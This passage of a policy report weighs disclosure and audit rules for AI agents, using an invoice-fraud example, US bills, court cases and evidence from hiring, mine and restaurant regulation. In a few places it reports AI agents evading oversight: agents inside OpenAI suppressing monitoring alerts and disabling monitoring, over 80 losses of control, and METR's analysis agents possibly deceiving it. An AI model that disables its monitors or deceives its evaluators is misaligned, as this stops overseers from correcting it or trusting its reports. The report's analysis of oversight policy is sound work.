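| **Further powers or duties** | Government could still block dangerous models | Government could block dangerous models | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

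The FRONTIER Act would let officials intervene but would not set binding standards for developers to meet in advance. This would be flexible, but developers might find it hard to predict when the government would step in, and officials might find it harder to defend a decision to block a model.

The MONITOR Act sets a clearer requirement, because a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. But approval at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing or internal deployment. The main model in the July attack was a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a release rule alone would not have stopped the attack.

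The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the view that verification and enforcement belong together. Evaluators inside a company could examine internal agents without waiting to be invited, and liability would give developers a financial reason to act on problems. However, most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and evaluators on site might still not see the right records.

All three proposals focus on powerful models, so the company with the invoice agent would still decide how much money its agent could send. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might help a third party who suffers a loss, but it is unclear whether an agent tricked by a fraudster would count as having taken an "unintended action" against the unpaid supplier. Banks may impose limits on ordinary business agents sooner than Congress does, through their conditions for opening an account.

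### Cost, independence and expertise

Thorough audits are expensive. METR estimates that its six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 in computing credits, not counting staff time. OpenAI provided the credits for free. A large developer could afford such an audit, but the cost would be out of proportion for one company's invoice agent.

A provider could spread the cost by commissioning one audit for all its customers. A €300,000 audit shared among 1,000 customers would cost each of them €300. Every customer would still have to check its own permissions and spending caps, because the provider's auditor would not see them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence, which would concentrate the expense where failures could do the most harm.

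Independence is harder to secure, because companies that choose and pay their auditors can favour lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

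METR avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from companies for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still needs companies to grant it access, and an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful accountability.

METR has publicly criticized a company that works with it. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other problems, it objected to the size of a staff survey and how Anthropic had framed the questions. The criticism did not end the arrangement, as METR later reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's August report. This is encouraging, but it is one company's response, and a legal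 right of access would protect auditors if other companies reacted worse to criticism.

There is also a shortage of people who can do this work. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to keep up with requests for evaluations. At OpenAI, METR had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had deceived it.

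Brundage and colleagues recommend tiered accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations, but accept that the field must grow quickly without lowering its standards. More auditors would also mean more people holding AI companies' secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive work (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). It still had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

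Mandatory audits of every business agent would therefore be unrealistic for now. The few available experts would be better employed examining the models and internal agents that could cause the most harm. A company's existing financial auditor or IT security staff could probably check that an invoice agent cannot edit bank details, or that a bank refuses payments above a cap, because these checks require much less specialised knowledge.

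## The case against new disclosure mandates

Opponents of new disclosure mandates argue that the rules' burdens outweigh their benefits, and that general law already lets authorities act when a company's agent does harm. Companies also have their own reasons to control their agents. The company in the invoice example loses money whenever its agent pays a fraudster, so it has good reason to phone suppliers about new bank details even if no law requires it to publish anything. That motive is weaker when someone else bears the loss, as Hugging Face did in July.

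Much of this case comes from companies that would have to comply, though their self-interest doesn't make the arguments wrong. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI is suing to block another California disclosure law, and the US Chamber of Commerce has challenged the state's climate reporting rules on similar grounds.

### Compliance costs

Every company under a disclosure rule needs lawyers to interpret it and staff to write the documents, and this work does not shrink in proportion to the company. Suppose this work costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, but 10% for one with $20 million. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

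A year later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, whose company specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that they might also be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the cost and delays came from building safeguards, so the moat argument is stronger against OpenAI's proposal than against a rule that only requires disclosure.

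Legislators can also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by applying its heaviest duties only above a revenue threshold. Opponents can reply that a later legislature may lower the threshold, or that large customers will pass their own paperwork on to small suppliers by contract. Thresholds also leave gaps in oversight, because a small provider's payment agent can empty a customer's account as easily as a large provider's can.

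Different state rules add to the expense. From 2027, a frontier developer will have to report the same critical safety incident to authorities in three states, on different deadlines. A federal law that overrode these state laws would remove the duplication. So far the laws are similar enough that a developer could meet the shortest deadline everywhere, but this will become harder if more states pass laws with different definitions.

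Companies already face a larger patchwork of state laws on data breach notification. All 50 states have their own, and no comprehensive federal law replaces them, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). This shows that national businesses can operate under divergent rules, but it also suggests that Congress may leave such a patchwork in place for a long time.

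### Helping attackers and competitors

Publishing a safeguard can help the people it is meant to stop. If the invoice company announces that it holds payments to any account changed in the past 30 days, a patient fraudster will wait until day 31. A developer that lists the attacks it tested for also reveals which ones it did not test.

Competitors also read these documents. In its lawsuit, xAI calls California's training-data law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argues that details of its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). The trial judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But he found that xAI had not identified its own secrets specifically enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to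 PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

The usual reply is to propose confidential reporting to a regulator or auditor, along with the redactions that state frontier AI laws already allow. This protects the details, but outsiders can't use them to check a company's compliance. The Midas Project could question OpenAI's compliance over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the framework and system card were public. A regulator's files would also be an attractive target for hackers.

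Publishing some information and giving the rest only to an auditor avoids some of this trade-off. The invoice provider could publish how many fraudulent payments its checks missed last year, which would be useful to customers but very little help to fraudsters. It could give the 30-day rule only to the auditor.

### Rules that discourage looking

A duty to report whatever a company discovers can make discovery expensive. Suppose the provider of the invoice agent is considering a €10,000 test with a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw early would save the provider €100,000, so the expected saving is €20,000 and the test is worth running.

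Now suppose a law requires the provider to report any serious flaw it finds, and each report costs €60,000 in legal fees and lost sales. With a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the law adds €12,000 to the expected cost of the test, bringing it to €22,000. The provider is now better off not testing, although its customers would be safer if it did.

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies some reason not to investigate the risks of their own systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.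 If OpenAI had investigated neither question, Bonta would have had less to cite. But he also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier warning signs, so a company that chooses not to investigate also takes a legal risk.

Periodic reports reduce the problem. If a company must report every quarter which tests it ran and what monitoring it had in place, whatever the results, a failure to test becomes visible. The summaries that California and Illinois require from large developers only partly achieve this, because they cover the assessments a developer has made and let the developer decide how thoroughly to investigate. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring would go further. Requiring the provider in the example to run the test would remove its option of remaining ignorant, although it might then choose a test that its agent was sure to pass.

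### Compelled speech in the United States

When an American government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech and has to satisfy the First Amendment. Much depends on how strictly a court reviews the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
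- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- *Zauderer review*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, so most survive.

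#### X Corp. v. Bonta

Opponents of disclosure laws rely heavily on a 2024 decision about social media. California had required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they handled such content. A platform that omitted or misrepresented material information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., the owner of X (formerly Twitter), sued.

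The trial judge applied Zauderer and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), holding that the reports on content categories probably violated the First Amendment. California defended the law as only a transparency measure, to which Judge Milan Smith responded, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that the reports were not advertisements and did more than describe the terms of a transaction. They made each company express a view on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

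The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith thought narrower rules could still inform users. For example, a platform might disclose whether it moderated a category without having to define it, or release a sample of the posts it had removed. The court did not decide whether those alternatives would be constitutional, or whether the state could require platforms to report their existing terms of service and describe how they enforced them.

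A developer could use this reasoning against parts of SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they assess "catastrophic risk." The state defined that category, and people disagree sharply about how likely such catastrophes are.

#### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and approximate size, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic content. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law "unconstitutional several times over", arguing that it compelled speech, took trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow.

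On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the Zauderer standard, which the Supreme Court has used mainly in cases about misleading advertising. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

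xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California told the appeal judges that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

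The judges' reasoning may matter more than who wins. A ruling that adopts a broad theory of compelled speech could also endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

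#### A clue from climate reporting

The Ninth Circuit ruled more recently, on 9 November, in the Chamber of Commerce's challenge to two California climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and to publish assessments of climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the distinction: a company's own emissions are facts about its past operations, whereas a risk assessment requires predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

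Neither the ruling nor the laws concern AI, and the decision is preliminary. But the same court could distinguish between disclosures about agents in a similar way. A count of the times a developer lost control of its agents resembles a company's report of its own emissions, while a forecast of catastrophic risk is more like the climate assessments that the court blocked. A requirement to report what customers do with their agents might also be blocked, because it concerns other companies' conduct.

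This favours the kind of disclosure that would be most useful for oversight. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts about products and not to make companies adopt the government's view of contested issues.

The climate ruling also weakens the speech argument as a case against regulating companies at all. The court rejected the risk reports partly on the ground that California could regulate emissions directly. A law that caps how much an agent can spend, or requires a separate login for approvals, doesn't compel the company to publish an opinion. Opponents who use the First Amendment against disclosure may therefore strengthen the case for enforceable limits. The First Amendment objection doesn't apply to the EU's rules.

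### What general law already covers

Opponents also argue that laws written for all businesses already apply to businesses that use agents. These laws have an advantage over AI-specific ones because they do not depend on a definition of "agent" or on the computing power used to train a model. They can therefore cover the invoice company and its provider, which most of the newer duties do not.

| Law | What must happen first | How it might apply to the invoice agent |
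|---|---|---|
| Incident rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Only if an attack through the agent caused a loss large enough to matter to shareholders |
| Securities law on misleading statements | A company misleads investors about something material | The company tells investors that its agent checks every payment, when it does not |
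| State breach-notification laws | Someone exposes certain kinds of personal information | The agent emails a payroll file to a fraudster; a misdirected payment alone would not count |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) powers | A company acts unfairly or deceptively | The provider advertises fraud checks that the agent lacks |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | A business does something unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | The same false advertising, if it reaches customers in California |

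The SEC rule gives a public company four business days to describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely effect on the business. But the clock starts only when the company decides that the incident is material, and most agent failures will never be material.

Securities law covers companies' ordinary claims about their agents as well as incidents. In *Agent Washing* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warns companies against exaggerating what their agents can do and against hiding weaknesses such as unreliability, poor audit records or dependence on human review. A claim that an agent "reviews contracts" is easier to test than a vague claim that AI "assists with analysis", because a regulator or customer can compare it with failure rates and the amount of human involvement. The invoice company's activity log could therefore be used as evidence against its marketing.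 This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but a company that says nothing about its agent's performance has fewer statements to defend.

Unlike the American breach laws, European data protection law governs how a company handles personal data even if nothing has leaked. It would apply to an agent that screens job applicants but has little bearing on one that sends a payment to the wrong business.

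#### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC has begun to use its general powers to investigate AI developers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena.

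Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. It would find it harder to act against a careless developer that never promised to be careful, unless it could show that the carelessness itself was unfair to consumers.

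#### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general acted sooner. In August a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency about the Hugging Face attack, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. He wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them and return improperly obtained money. He also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents would come to $400,000, but the sum could be far larger if the court counted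 every customer who relied on a misleading promise as a separate violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had responded to the attack openly, with detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards.

California Attorney General Bonta did not need a statute about AI to bring the suit, which supports the claim that general law applies to AI agents. His investigation also led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27. But he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company may not answer a subpoena fully, and an investigator has to know enough to send one.

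### Alarming behaviour before any harm

General law is weakest before anything has gone badly wrong. According to Merken and Scarcella, a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, consumer harm or a sector-specific rule. A bill in Congress, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

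The same gap exists in ordinary business. Suppose a clerk at one company notices that its invoice agent has accepted new bank details from a suspicious email, and stops the payment. No money is lost and no personal data is exposed. The provider may fix the fault quietly, or decide it was a one-off, while hundreds of other customers run the same agent.

Opponents of mandates could answer that customers can demand quick warnings in their contracts. A large customer could probably negotiate this, but a small one may have to accept the provider's standard terms. Contracts also don't protect outsiders. Hugging Face could not have used one to make OpenAI warn it about experimental agents in a test that Hugging Face knew nothing about.

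Bonta's nuisance claim might narrow the gap, because he argues that the way OpenAI develops models contributed to the July attack and puts the public at risk of future ones. If the court agrees, a state could act against dangerous practices before they harm anyone else, though it would still have to learn of them first.

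## Do disclosure rules produce information and change conduct?

A state can't act against a dangerous practice it doesn't know about. Supporters of disclosure duties expect the duties to supply that knowledge and make companies more careful. The duties that cover AI agents are too new to have produced good evidence of either effect. Experiments on individual reviewers can't settle the matter because they don't show what companies do. The best available evidence comes from voluntary disclosure, a New York City law on hiring software, and older rules for mines and restaurants.

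### What companies publish about their agents

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products and kept 30. They filled in 45 fields for each, including the underlying model, stop controls and safety tests. They used only public material and did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% replied in some form, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

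| What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself, rather than only for its model | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Stable technical details that let a website recognise the agent | 7 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

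The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also develop the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says that many developers treat safety work on the underlying model as enough, and that very few publish tests of how the agent itself plans and uses its tools and memory.

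The products most like the invoice agent are the 13 "enterprise" agents, which automate business tasks. The researchers found no information for 66% of these agents' safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products. Providers of enterprise agents tend to publish security certificates instead, and generally leave customers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. HubSpot, for example, discloses that an outside firm tried to break into its agent product, but not what methods the firm used or what it found. A buyer would learn little from this about whether an agent accepts forged invoices.

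A company that leaves a field blank may still have tested its agent thoroughly and shared the results only with customers. The index is therefore evidence against expecting companies to publish safety evidence unprompted, but not against the claim that they have their own reasons to control their agents.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition, also found ample information about what agents could do and little about safety, but it used different selection criteria, so there is no reliable trend yet. The 2025 edition stops at 31 December 2025, seven months before the EU's notice duty took effect. If researchers repeated the survey now, they could use the figure of 21 agents with no documented default as a baseline for judging that duty.

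### What model developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. One of the index's researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was also the first author of the California report that made the case for disclosure.

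The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2025 average is not directly comparable because that edition changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Harder questions would lower scores even if every company disclosed as much as before. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

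The rise in 2024 is more informative about disclosure rules. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on public information, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. A specific request backed by a public ranking can evidently produce information. But a company can ignore a voluntary request the next year, and in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 developers.

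The scores also weaken the argument that only large firms can afford disclosure, since Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Google or Meta, finished in the top three with IBM. However, answering researchers costs less than answering a regulator that can impose fines. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but this may only mean that more open companies were more willing to sign.

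Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Information about use after release matters most for overseeing agents, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to lead developers to disclose much of it.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to disclose information about some of the software they use in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must check the software for race and sex bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the software. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law was not written for agents, but it covers a similar situation, in which a business buys an automated system from a provider and uses it on outsiders who cannot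 see how it works.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these disclosures as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

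A longer search did not find many more. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) spent hundreds of hours looking and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track job applicants. The law does not cover all of that software. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, which makes it harder to see whether their results improved.

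#### Suspiciously good results

The audits report an *impact ratio*, which compares how often different groups succeed. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

The software may have been that fair, but employers with poor results also had a reason to stay silent. Local Law 144 does not ban biased software, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The city's maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. In a companion study, auditors reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

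Missing data can also make a result look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If another 20 applicants who did not state their sex were women, and only two of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could hide ratios below 0.8 in the published audits.

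#### How employers could decide that the law did not apply

Under the city's rules, hiring software is covered only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the software's score or ranking;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. One ranks applicants by the software's score and must publish an audit. The other says its managers give more weight to interviews, so it publishes nothing. Outsiders cannot see how much weight the managers give the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

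Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that publishes nothing might not use such software, might believe it is exempt, or might be hiding a bad audit. Applicants, researchers and regulators cannot tell which, so a study that counts the employers that comply cannot show how many break the law.

The law seems to have changed what some employers do. One company told the researchers that it has stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in New York but still uses them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited. The managers who replaced the software may have been more biased than the software, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for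 human decisions.

#### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 helpline never reached the department responsible. One test caller was advised to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

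The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. So even where companies had disclosed audits, the department missed most of the potential violations that the auditors identified.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. This is not very reassuring, since an authority that rarely looks will find little evidence either way. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints. But it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, so an employer that wrongly publishes nothing will remain hard to catch.

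#### Lessons for rules on agents

Local Law 144 imposed costs and produced little information, so opponents of disclosure mandates can fairly cite it. But much of the failure came from the law's scope and enforcement, which legislators could design differently in a rule for AI agents.

A company could easily avoid the rule in the same way for an invoice agent, by having a clerk approve payments in batches of several hundred and then claiming that the agent only assists. A better test would be whether the agent's login allows it to send money or change bank details, because an inspector can check that without asking how much the clerk relies on the agent.

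Legislators could also require every company above a certain size to file a return, even if only to state that it has no such agent. Failing to file would then be a violation, and regulators could punish a false return more easily than they could punish a company for interpreting the rules in its own favor. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers file audits in a common format in a single repository, which would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching.

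Some newer laws repeat a weakness of New York's. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's rules on employment software, which take effect in October 2027, apply when the output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Employers will have to judge whether it is, much as they judge their own conduct in New York. Connecticut requires more detailed notices than New York but no bias audit, so applicants will learn the software's name and what data it uses without learning how it treats different groups.

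### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Much stronger evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from American mines. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include safety violations in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency had already been publishing these records on its website for a decade. The rule revealed almost nothing new, but it put the information in front of investors.

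Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used *difference-in-differences*. They measured how safety changed at mines whose owners had to follow the rule, then subtracted the change at other mines over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a general improvement in equipment. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Their trends had matched from 2000 until the rule took effect, and both groups had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that applied to all mines.

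At mines subject to the rule, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to other mines. The fall in injuries matters most because it suggests that the mines became safer, not just better at passing inspections. But the coal mines among them also became less productive, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Investor pressure probably explains at least part of the effect. When a company reported that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

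This study supports putting disclosure first, and it supports the proposal that the SEC should specify which AI incidents companies must report to investors. But government inspectors, who visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, produced the figures in the mine reports. No inspector counts invoice agents' errors. If each provider counted its own, the one that looked hardest would appear to have the worst product. The mine study therefore shows what disclosure can add to outside verification, and is weaker evidence for disclosure on its own. Investors are also unlikely to react to one misdirected payment as they would to a mine where workers are in immediate danger.

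### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display after hygiene inspections. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, diners responded to the grades, and hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The grades became a famous example of successful disclosure, and supporters often cited the fall in illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading.

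That finding is now in serious doubt. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer record shows that a very large salmonella outbreak struck southern California shortly before grading began. Illness was already falling from that peak, so Los Angeles would have improved relative to the rest of the state even without grades.

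They then applied the original method to other southern California counties that had not changed their grading policies. They found almost the same "effect" there, which suggests the method was detecting the end of the outbreak. When they corrected a separate problem in the statistical model, the effect of grading disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern even if grading had no effect. The claim of a 20% reduction should carry little weight in debates about AI.

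The findings on inspection scores and diners' choices still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. But higher scores do not guarantee cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. Providers of AI agents could similarly learn to raise a published safety score without making their agents safer.

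Where people see the information also matters. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, when the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores on San Francisco restaurants' pages, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. Similarly, an invoice company is more likely to use a warning that appears when it gives an AI agent access to its bank than one on page 90 of a system card.

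### When disclosure works, and the invoice agent

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil offer an influential account of why some disclosure policies succeed. Recipients have to understand the information and be able to act on it, and their actions have to matter to the discloser. The account has lost some of its support because they used restaurant grading in Los Angeles as a model case. It still fits the mine study well, because investors could understand a danger order and hurt the owner by selling their shares.

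The table applies these conditions to the invoice agent. The third row describes a disclosure that no current law requires.

| Disclosure | Can the recipient understand it? | Can the recipient act on it? | Does that matter to the discloser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a supplier that AI handles its invoices | Yes | Barely; it can ask to deal with a person | Not much, unless the supplier is hard to replace |
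| The model's system card, read by the invoice company | Partly; it describes the model, not the agent | Yes, by limiting the agent's permissions | Hardly; the developer has many other customers |
| The share of forged invoices each provider's agent pays in a standard test | Yes | Yes, before buying or renewing | Yes, if customers can switch |
| Incident report to a regulator | Yes, with enough expert staff | Only with legal powers | Yes, if the regulator can impose a penalty |

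The standard test looks most promising because it gives customers a number they can use. Suppose the company receives 50 forged invoices a year, averaging €8,000 each. An agent that pays 4% of them would cost the company €16,000 a year, while a rival that pays 1% would cost €4,000. If switching cost €30,000, the company would recover that in two and a half years. It might well decide to stay, but it could use the figures to negotiate a lower price or to justify checking new bank details by telephone.

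Disclosure to customers works less well when somebody else suffers the harm. The supplier who waits five weeks for payment did not choose the agent and cannot cancel the contract. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project can sometimes act for outsiders, but they are few and cannot compel change. The case for enforceable limits is therefore strongest where the people at risk are not the provider's customers.

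### What study would settle the matter for agents

A convincing study would measure agents' behavior independently of companies' own reports, because a disclosure rule changes how carefully companies count failures. If reported failures doubled after a new law, the cause could be worse agents or more honest reporting.

A regulator could send forged invoices to test versions of many providers' agents every month. It could publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the providers and give the other half their results privately for a year. If the agents with published results improved more, public exposure would be the likely reason, because both groups of providers would have learned about their agents' weaknesses. Adding a third group that received no results would show how much providers gain from the information alone.

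Using planted forgeries would also make the study much smaller, and so less able to detect real effects. In an earlier version of their restaurant paper, Ho and colleagues warned that better research designs could not detect even substantial effects, because a small number of outbreaks caused most hospitalisations. Serious agent failures may be just as unevenly spread.

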